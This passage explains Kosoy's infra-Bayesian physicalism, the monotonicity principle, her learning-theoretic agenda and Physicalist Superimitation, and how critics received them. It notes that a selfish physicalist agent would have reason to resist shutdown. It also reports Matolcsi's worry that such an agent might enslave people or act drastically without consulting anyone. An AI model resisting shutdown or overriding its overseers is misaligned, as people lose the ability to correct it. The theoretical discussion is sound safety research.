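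The bridge transform then determines which programs are running. It turns the belief over Φ × Γ into a belief over Φ × 2^Γ × Γ, where 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ. The new component is a subset α containing every assignment of outputs consistent with the physical facts. If all the assignments in α agree on a program's output, the universe is running that program. Informally, a program is running if the universe would have looked different had the program's output been different.

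Consider one program that outputs 0 or 1, and a universe that consists of one bit on a screen. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but knows how the screen depends on it:

| Screen | Chance of showing 1 if the output is 0 | Chance of showing 1 if the output is 1 | Lowest probability that the program is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies it 80% of the time, otherwise shows the opposite | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
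| Ignores it and shows a random bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column follows from the definition in the paper. A distribution over Φ × 2^Γ × Γ belongs to the bridge transform only if, whenever we change the outputs by a fixed rule and discard the cases in which the new output is not in α, Θ allows what remains. When the program isn't running, α contains both outputs, so we can change either output to the other without discarding anything. The weight on "not running" for each screen bit therefore can't exceed the probability of that bit under either output. With the 80% screen, a 0 has probability 0.8 under one output and 0.2 under the other, so the weight is at most 0.2. The same limit applies to a 1, so the program has a probability of at most 0.4 of not running and at least 0.6 of running.

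Kosoy and Appel prove in general that, for a program with two outputs, the highest probability that it isn't running is the overlap between the two distributions over physical states. The 80% screen behaves exactly like a screen that copies the output 60% of the time and otherwise shows a random bit.

The test wouldn't work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent gave each output a probability of exactly one half, changing every 0 to a 1 would put more than half of the probability on 1. The hypothesis doesn't allow that, so the program would count as running even if what the screen showed didn't depend on it.

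### The red room

To find itself in a hypothetical universe, the agent looks for its own source code, which a program can always obtain by a standard trick called quining. The code takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. To test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, for example, the agent considers its code with a red room as the input and checks whether the universe would look different if the output were "raise the left hand" instead of "raise the right hand". If so, the universe is running the agent on that input, so the agent sees a red room.

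Observations therefore count as evidence without any bridge rules. An agent that has seen a red room knows that the true universe runs its code on that input. (Formally, it chooses a whole policy in advance, as in UDT, so a universe that never runs the agent simply has no bearing on its choice.)

The towel is no longer a problem either. A law of physics that changes when this camera goes black has to single out the camera in the universe, and the paper estimates that this lengthens the law's description by roughly the length of the agent's source code. Theories of the agent's origin also become useful, because a hypothesis has more influence on the agent's choices if it makes the agent's existence likely.

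### Copies, values and memories

A physicalist agent treats a universe with ten identical copies of itself the same as a universe with one, because the bridge transform only determines whether the universe runs the agent on a given input. Some philosophers hold instead that you should think yourself ten times as likely to be in the universe with ten copies. Kosoy defended the agent's approach by questioning what counts as a copy. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI, but she saw no clear line between that case and one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or one with thicker wires. Copies with different experiences still count separately, so the same universe can run the agent seeing a red room and the agent seeing a green one.

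The agent's values are also about computations, since the loss function it tries to minimize depends on which programs are running and what they output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its code with the experience of a nice bath as input. A paperclip maximizer would choose a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and want the universe to run that model with many paperclips in it. An agent with this kind of loss function can care about things it never observes. Kosoy and Appel avoided defining values directly over physical states because the agent would then need rules for translating quantum fields into paperclips, which would bring back all the problems of bridge rules.

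The drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan described someone who wants chairs if physics is classical but sofas if it is quantum. A physicalist agent can't have this preference, nor can it tell a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy accepted this and suggested that some people might find it liberating not to worry about whether they live in a simulation.

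Someone could run the agent's code on a made-up history, and an agent that had to allow for this could never trust its memories enough to learn from them. The theory therefore makes the agent responsible for an action only if the universe also ran the agent's code on every earlier stage of the same history, and if the agent would really have taken the actions it remembers. The history must be continuous logically but not physically, so an agent that wakes from anesthesia and carries on where it left off still qualifies. Similarly, the computer that the agent uses for experiments must have returned only correct results.

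### The monotonicity principle

The last column of the table gives only the lowest probability that the program is running. The highest is 1 for all three screens, even the one that doesn't depend on the program. Kosoy's reason is that a finer description of the universe may always reveal more computation. We can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and a program that leaves no trace at one level may leave one at a finer level. For instance, a screen that shows random bits might sit in front of a chip whose temperature depends on the program's output. Since the agent can't be certain that any description is the finest, it can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't.

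Suppose the agent wants to prevent a program from running, and assigns a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case is always that the program runs, so the expected loss is 10 with every screen, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. If the agent instead wants the program to run, and assigns the loss of 10 when it doesn't, the three screens give expected losses of 0, 4 and 10. Only a desire for more computation can affect what the agent does. A physicalist agent can therefore never prefer that a computation not be run, which is the monotonicity principle.

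Filan objected that one program might be a happy person and another an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist, and the agent can't welcome one and oppose the other. Kosoy agreed, and called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. The principle also makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, so it has a reason to resist being shut down, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse.

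Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses: something is wrong with the formalism, people who prefer death are implicitly allowing for some kind of afterlife, we should accept the consequences, or perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. They thought the last was the most plausible. They also argued that an AI with this flaw might still serve people well. It would choose wrongly between total destruction and something even worse, but things would already have gone terribly wrong by then. This is less reassuring if the AI might create several separate worlds, some of them bad, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that they may have overlooked other failures. A year later Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

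*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original "liberal" transform includes every possibility that the hypothesis allows, however much extra computation it involves. The new "conservative" transform starts from the possibilities with as little computation as the hypothesis permits. For the three screens, it gives probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 that the program is running, so the agent that dislikes the program now expects losses of 10, 6 and 0 and can prefer the screen that ignores the program. The agent can also avoid simulating a suffering person in full detail, and if it has several copies, it no longer has to care only about the best-off one.

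The repair gives up a property called refinement, which says that narrowing a hypothesis should never add possibilities to the result. Suppose the universe has only one physical state, and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes that the program isn't running. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, because an agent in this theory can't know an output that nothing has computed. Learning more has added a possibility that the agent had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* doesn't settle whether it does, and names the lack of any learning theory for physicalist agents as the biggest remaining gap.

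### Proofs and conjectures in 2022

By the time of the interview, Kosoy and Appel had proved the basic properties of the bridge transform for finite sets. They had also checked that, in a world that has a Cartesian boundary and where nobody simulates the agent, a selfish physicalist agent assigns every policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent would in the older theory.

They had not proved any bound on the loss of an agent that has to learn. Kosoy told Filan that simple bounds should be feasible to prove. For example, an agent that can discover which universe it is in through an experiment that loses it nothing should do as well as if it had known from the start. The rule about continuous memories is meant to make such bounds possible, so it remains tentative until they are proved.

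Kosoy conjectured that a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem would hold for physicalist agents and rule out attacks through malign priors. Under Aumann's theorem, two rational people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. The theorem doesn't cover Cartesian agents, because each has a prior about its own observations. An AI could therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its makers, with the same evidence, conclude that it isn't. Physicalist agents all describe the universe from the outside, so a version of the theorem might apply to them. The paper makes the weaker claim that the attacks remain possible, but that malign hypotheses lose their overwhelming advantage once the true hypothesis no longer needs bridge rules.

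She was also unsure whether designers would have to build physicalism into an agent. A Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism by running a short version of its own code there. Even then, she said, anyone analyzing the agent would need the theory to understand what it believed.

### A test on quantum mechanics

Kosoy regarded quantum mechanics as a test case, because physicists disagree about what exists according to the theory. The Born rule gives the probabilities for any single measurement, but the theory provides no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, such as position and momentum. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the wave function collapses to one result when someone makes an observation, while in the many-worlds interpretation every result occurs in some branch of reality.

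Kosoy sketched for Filan a construction that gives every measurable quantity a value. Each quantity obeys the Born rule separately, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how they correlate. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one with the least computation, so the universe is, in Kosoy's words, "really lazy". She believed this reproduced the usual predictions with "no multiverse", except in exotic experiments on the agent itself. She had worked out the details only in simple cases.

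The full version, published in February 2024 as *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, corrects parts of this sketch. It models an agent that has a memory tape and repeatedly observes and acts on a quantum environment. A single measurement with two possible results is enough to refute the hoped-for claims that the theory gives exactly the Copenhagen probabilities and that only one copy of the agent exists. The write-up therefore describes the theory as a form of many-worlds interpretation.

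Weaker versions of the claims hold. The probability that no copy of the agent experiences an event can be close to 1 if the Born rule makes the event very unlikely, and is close to 0 if the Born rule makes it very likely. If the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, the best achievable average loss approaches the Copenhagen value over time.

The two interpretations lead to different choices in the case of Wigner's friend, in which a friend measures a particle inside a laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend believes her own measurement collapsed the wave function, she will mispredict Wigner's result and may therefore choose a worse policy. The physicalist agent chooses correctly in the example the write-up analyzes.

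This is still a toy model that separates the agent from its environment by hand, which physicalism was supposed to make unnecessary. In a later review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called the work a milestone and used a new name for the theory, Formal Computational Realism. She now says that several branches can coexist, though not all of them, and that under normal conditions any statistical test by any copy of the agent will eventually confirm the Copenhagen probabilities. But some of the proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, and nobody has yet redone them for the version of the theory that drops it.

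## Kosoy's research agenda and how listeners received the episodes

Infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism are parts of a larger programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She set it out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an April 2023 status report, partly because people kept mistaking the whole programme for infra-Bayesianism. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design pursues its user's goals.

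Kosoy compares such proofs to those in cryptography. A provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, and a proof about an AI would likewise apply only if the real system met its assumptions. But researchers could then check a definite list of assumptions instead of a chain of informal arguments, any of which might be wrong. She also doubts that experiments alone can show how an AI will behave at a larger scale or in new surroundings.

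When people ask why some abstract subproblem matters for safety, Kosoy argues that any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands creates a dilemma. An AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, while an AI with it will probably pursue the wrong goals, because few possible goals are good and its designers have failed to account for something significant. The argument assumes that safety depends on building a protective AI. People who hope to contain AI systems, or correct them as problems appear, may not accept that assumption.

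### From an ideal agent to real ones

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which combines the Solomonoff prior with maximizing expected utility. Kosoy lists five problems with it. No computer can run AIXI. It does well on average over the environments in its prior, but it isn't guaranteed to do well in any particular one. It values only what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. It needs bridge rules. It also describes a perfect agent without explaining how to recognize an imperfect one or work out what that agent wants. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to supply some of the missing guarantees, while physicalism deals with bridge rules and lets an agent value things it doesn't observe.

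Neither theory solves the problem of traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose action A leads to a permanently good state and action B to a permanently bad one in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. The agent can find out which world it is in only by risking the permanently bad state, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both. Kosoy suggests starting with actions that people already know to be safe and using them to discover more. She also proposes "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs on an internal computer and learn from the results before they act, since running most programs does no lasting harm.

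In the second interview, Kosoy told Filan that she approaches such problems by making the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove. She proves it, then tries to remove the assumptions one by one. If the mathematics leads to a conclusion that makes no sense for the original problem, she revises the model. The simplifications let her study each problem separately at first, but the lines of work have to merge as she removes the assumptions.

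### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposal for an aligned AI is Physicalist Superimitation, which she used to call PreDCA. A superimitator works out what a person is trying to achieve, rather than copying what they do, and pursues it more effectively, chiefly because it has more computing power. Kosoy offers this as an example of where the theory might lead, and says the case for the agenda doesn't depend on it.

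The AI begins with a physicalist prior over hypotheses about the universe. For each hypothesis, the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running, and the AI then has to decide which of these are agents. Any behavior maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior, so Kosoy's measure of agency includes a penalty for complexity. A program scores highly if it is good at maximizing some utility function that is simple to describe. A utility function that rewards whatever the program does takes about as many bits to write down as the program itself, so it adds almost nothing to the program's score.

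Next, the AI has to pick out its user from all the agents in the hypothetical universe, which may include animals, aliens and other AIs. Kosoy imagines switching it on in a room with the user, who can read all of its output while a camera shows it much of what the user does. Early in the AI's history, the two therefore influence each other quickly and directly, and no other agent has this relationship with the AI. The AI discards any hypothesis in which it doesn't find exactly one such agent. Kosoy warns that no other agents can be in the room, or the result could be an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.

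The AI then infers the user's utility function under each remaining hypothesis. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole prior, evaluating each hypothesis with the utility function inferred under it. The AI considers only what the user wanted before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

Kosoy hopes to prove that such an AI would approximately maximize the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI would start from those beliefs and then learn from evidence that the user doesn't have, so it wouldn't be limited to what the user knows.

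Several steps in this argument are unproved, including Kosoy's conjecture that physicalist agents would agree, which she needs to rule out malign simulations. She argues informally that anyone who simulates the AI's view of the world must also simulate the user the AI is watching. A physicalist user would then take the simulation as seriously as the AI does. But the simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, which the user would not recognize as themselves. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be good enough to fool the AI, and that the AI could also count crude copies as users.

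The step from behavior to values has more serious problems. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a certain sense. According to a later note in the report, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold. Even a true version would apply only to perfect optimizers, whose performance the AI could not improve. With imperfect ones, such as people, errors in inferring the utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it better. Kosoy proposes giving the AI a clear advantage, such as faster computers, but she has no theorem showing that this is enough.

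She also has to assume that people have utility functions. She defends this by comparing it to the sun's center of mass, a concept astronomers use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that asking whether an AI is "good" assumes that people have reasonably definite values. It remains unclear whether people are physicalist agents, especially under the original theory's monotonicity principle.

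In 2023 Kosoy described the proposal as an informal model. The next stages would be a rigorous toy model and then a semi-realistic one, which people could perhaps build if all other AI research stopped and they had 100 years. She was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure it would do so in time.

### What followed the promises of 2021

In the first interview, Kosoy told Filan (2021) that she and Appel had derived regret bounds for some toy settings and wanted bounds for more interesting ones. She expected the first paper to cover bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, or Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which its choices also affect the situation it faces next. Her master's thesis, which she posted in May 2024, gave bounds for a class of bandits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel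 and Kosoy, 2025) gave a much more general result.

Their agent acts for T rounds. In each round it chooses an action a, sees an observation, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1 that depends on both. A model M assigns each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. Nature can pick a different member of the set every round and can react to what the agent has done before. The value of a model is the highest reward per round that some action guarantees:

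v(M) = max over a of min { E(r; μ) : μ in M(a) }

If M is true, the agent's regret is T · v(M) minus its expected total reward, in the worst environment that M allows.

An example from Aryal and colleagues shows how much this definition matters. One slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. The second machine guarantees a probability of at least 0.4, so an agent that always plays it has no regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense. But if the probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 less per round than it would on the first machine, and it never switches. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, and by that standard the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

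Appel and Kosoy's main theorem bounds the regret of an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions, which turns forecasts into actions:

regret ≤ 2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the forecasts, α limits their total overestimate of rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. D(ε), a version of the "decision-estimation coefficient", measures how much reward the agent risks losing per round because it can't yet distinguish some models from its current forecast. The agent can detect finer differences when ε is smaller.

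Accurate forecasts can't be very overoptimistic with ordinary probabilities, but they can with sets of probabilities. Suppose a true model specifies only that an option's average reward is at least 0.7. If the average is actually 0.8 and the forecast is always 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the model but too high. The forecaster is a simulated betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, with an added pessimist who profits if the forecasts are too optimistic. With N models, β is at most ln(2N/δ), so going from a thousand models to a million raises this bound by only about 7.

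If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T, so four times as many rounds produce about twice the regret, and the average regret per round tends to zero. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c less than 1. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds still differ. When D(ε) shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as T^(1/2), ignoring the effect of forecasting error.

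For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound is proportional to the dimension of the set of models, while the old one grew with the square of that dimension. For MDPs with T episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, the new regret bound grows as √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

Kosoy has therefore delivered the bounds she promised, about four years later, but they are still far from a practical algorithm. Appel and Kosoy's method for MDPs isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match it. The environment resets after each episode, so the agent never faces a permanent trap. The bound also grows with the number of states, which would be enormous in any detailed model of the real world. The agent Aryal and colleagues built handles only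 stateless problems and small sets of hypotheses.

Work on game theory has moved more slowly. In 2021 Kosoy thought it should be possible to prove that infra-Bayesian agents learn to play only "rationalizable" strategies, meaning those that make sense if the other players are also rational. Her 2023 report has a straightforward result only for two-player zero-sum games. Each player can treat the other as Murphy, and if they can randomize and their hypotheses cover the game, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing strategy alone. In a later review of the report, she called "infra-Bayesian haggling" the most promising approach to interactions among several agents. Her student Hanna Gabor wrote up the idea in 2024.

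The third promise was a new logic, in which intersecting two convex sets works like "and" and taking all mixtures of their members works like "or". An agent could use these operations to build complex hypotheses from simple ones. Kosoy hoped that some problems would be easier to compute in this logic than in classical logic. By 2023 she had found hints of this but no proof, and technical difficulties had kept her from fully defining the most natural version.

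### Listeners and the people who tried to help them

A listener who had studied humanities paused the first episode at 28:19 to look up what a convex set of probabilities was. They had never had to do this for an AXRP episode before, and the explanations they found online required linear algebra. Filan replied that listeners could follow the interview without the definition, and that perhaps he should have said so in the recording. Rohin Shah, a more expert listener, credited the episode with helping him understand the posts well enough to summarise them.

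LessWrong users organized a listening party, with half an hour for the recording or transcript and an hour and a half for discussion. One participant had found the eight mathematical posts too scary to read. Another asked for an explanation for a five-year-old, and was told to imagine that an evil deity named Murphy had picked the worst possible world for them. When someone was unsure how learning a particular hypothesis works in the theory, Filan admitted that during the interview he "didn't understand infra-Bayesian learning theory and was too afraid to ask".

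A more technical question was how very bleak hypotheses ever stop dominating the decisions of an agent that plans for the worst. The answer was that a hypothesis keeps its weight after an update only to the extent that the agent's actions still make a difference under it. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does drops out, and the agent acts on those under which it still has some hope.

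A year later, Filan told Kosoy that many people were putting off reading the posts because they looked mathematical, and asked her why anyone should read them. She replied that non-realizability gets in the way of many attempts to model AI, including agents that modify themselves or build smarter successors.

By then others were trying to make the theory more accessible. The index page *Infra-Bayesianism* lists a March 2022 job advertisement for someone to help communicate it, and a set of exercises and a video series for beginners from that September. In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. The prize grew to $1,480, and 75 percent of it went to David Matolcsi, a mathematician who had studied under Kosoy. Diffractor and Kosoy now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* rather than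 their own posts, because those use obsolete notation and weren't written with teaching in mind.

### A critical student

Two months before he published his explanation, Matolcsi posted a mostly critical review of the theory, drawing on a three-and-a-half-month fellowship in which Kosoy mentored him. He agreed that infra-Bayesianism handles Newcomb-like problems well and improves on classical theory when the truth is not among the hypotheses. But he had expected the pages of formulas to contain solutions, and found mostly definitions and conjectures. The theory didn't address traps, which he considered AIXI's most serious flaw. He advised newcomers to try the problems their own way before studying Kosoy's approach.

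Matolcsi was harsher about physicalism, which he considered a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle. The principle means an agent can't count torment as a loss, so he argued that it would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy had argued that in a finite universe every hell takes up room that the agent could use for something it values. Matolcsi answered that the agent might still enslave everyone on Earth to speed up its expansion into space, and said he would rather face an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips. He also distrusted any AI that maximizes an inferred utility function, since it might do something drastic after an unexpected discovery in physics. He wanted one that would report the discovery and let people decide.

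In a reply that Matolcsi quoted, Kosoy conceded that her answers to such objections might be completely wrong, but she thought that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to find out than philosophical argument. Since then, Appel and Kosoy's bounds have supplied some of the performance guarantees that Matolcsi found lacking, and the non-monotonic version of physicalism removes the principle he objected to most.

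A commenter on the review criticized the one area where Matolcsi had praised the theory without much reservation. The commenter asked why certain cases couldn't simply be crossed out, if the Nirvana trick assigns them infinite reward only so that the agent will ignore them. Kosoy replied that the point was learning, because a classical reinforcement learner never reaches the best payoff in some of the repeated games that her convergence result covers. She had come to think that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in games that are not pseudo-causal. To learn, an agent must drop any hypothesis that rules out what it has just seen, so it can't keep following a plan that makes sense only under that hypothesis. "There is being updateless, and then there is being too updateless", she wrote. She later added a correction from her spouse, Marcus Ogren, that a physicalist agent would take one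 box in a repeated version of the full-box transparent problem, though it would still depart from UDT in more complicated cases.

Matolcsi's broadest objection was that real AI systems may never resemble the ideal agents that Kosoy studies. He accepted that the theory of perfect chess play can help predict how a grandmaster will respond to a crude opening trap. But he doubted that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped Napoleon's teacher raise him to be peaceful. He expected the first dangerous AI to be, like Napoleon, a jumble of rules of thumb.

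Kosoy's agenda allows two ways around this. Researchers might build AI on principles they understand, or show that deep learning already approximates the kind of ideal learner her theory describes. Matolcsi thought both unlikely. Kosoy gives work on deep learning lower priority because many academics already study it, and because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe.

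Later reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about whether to leave such problems to AI. One thought this kind of mathematical work was overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another thought it was underrated and asked who was working out "what those armies of researchers are supposed to do". This reviewer suggested that Kosoy's open problems might be a good place for them to start.
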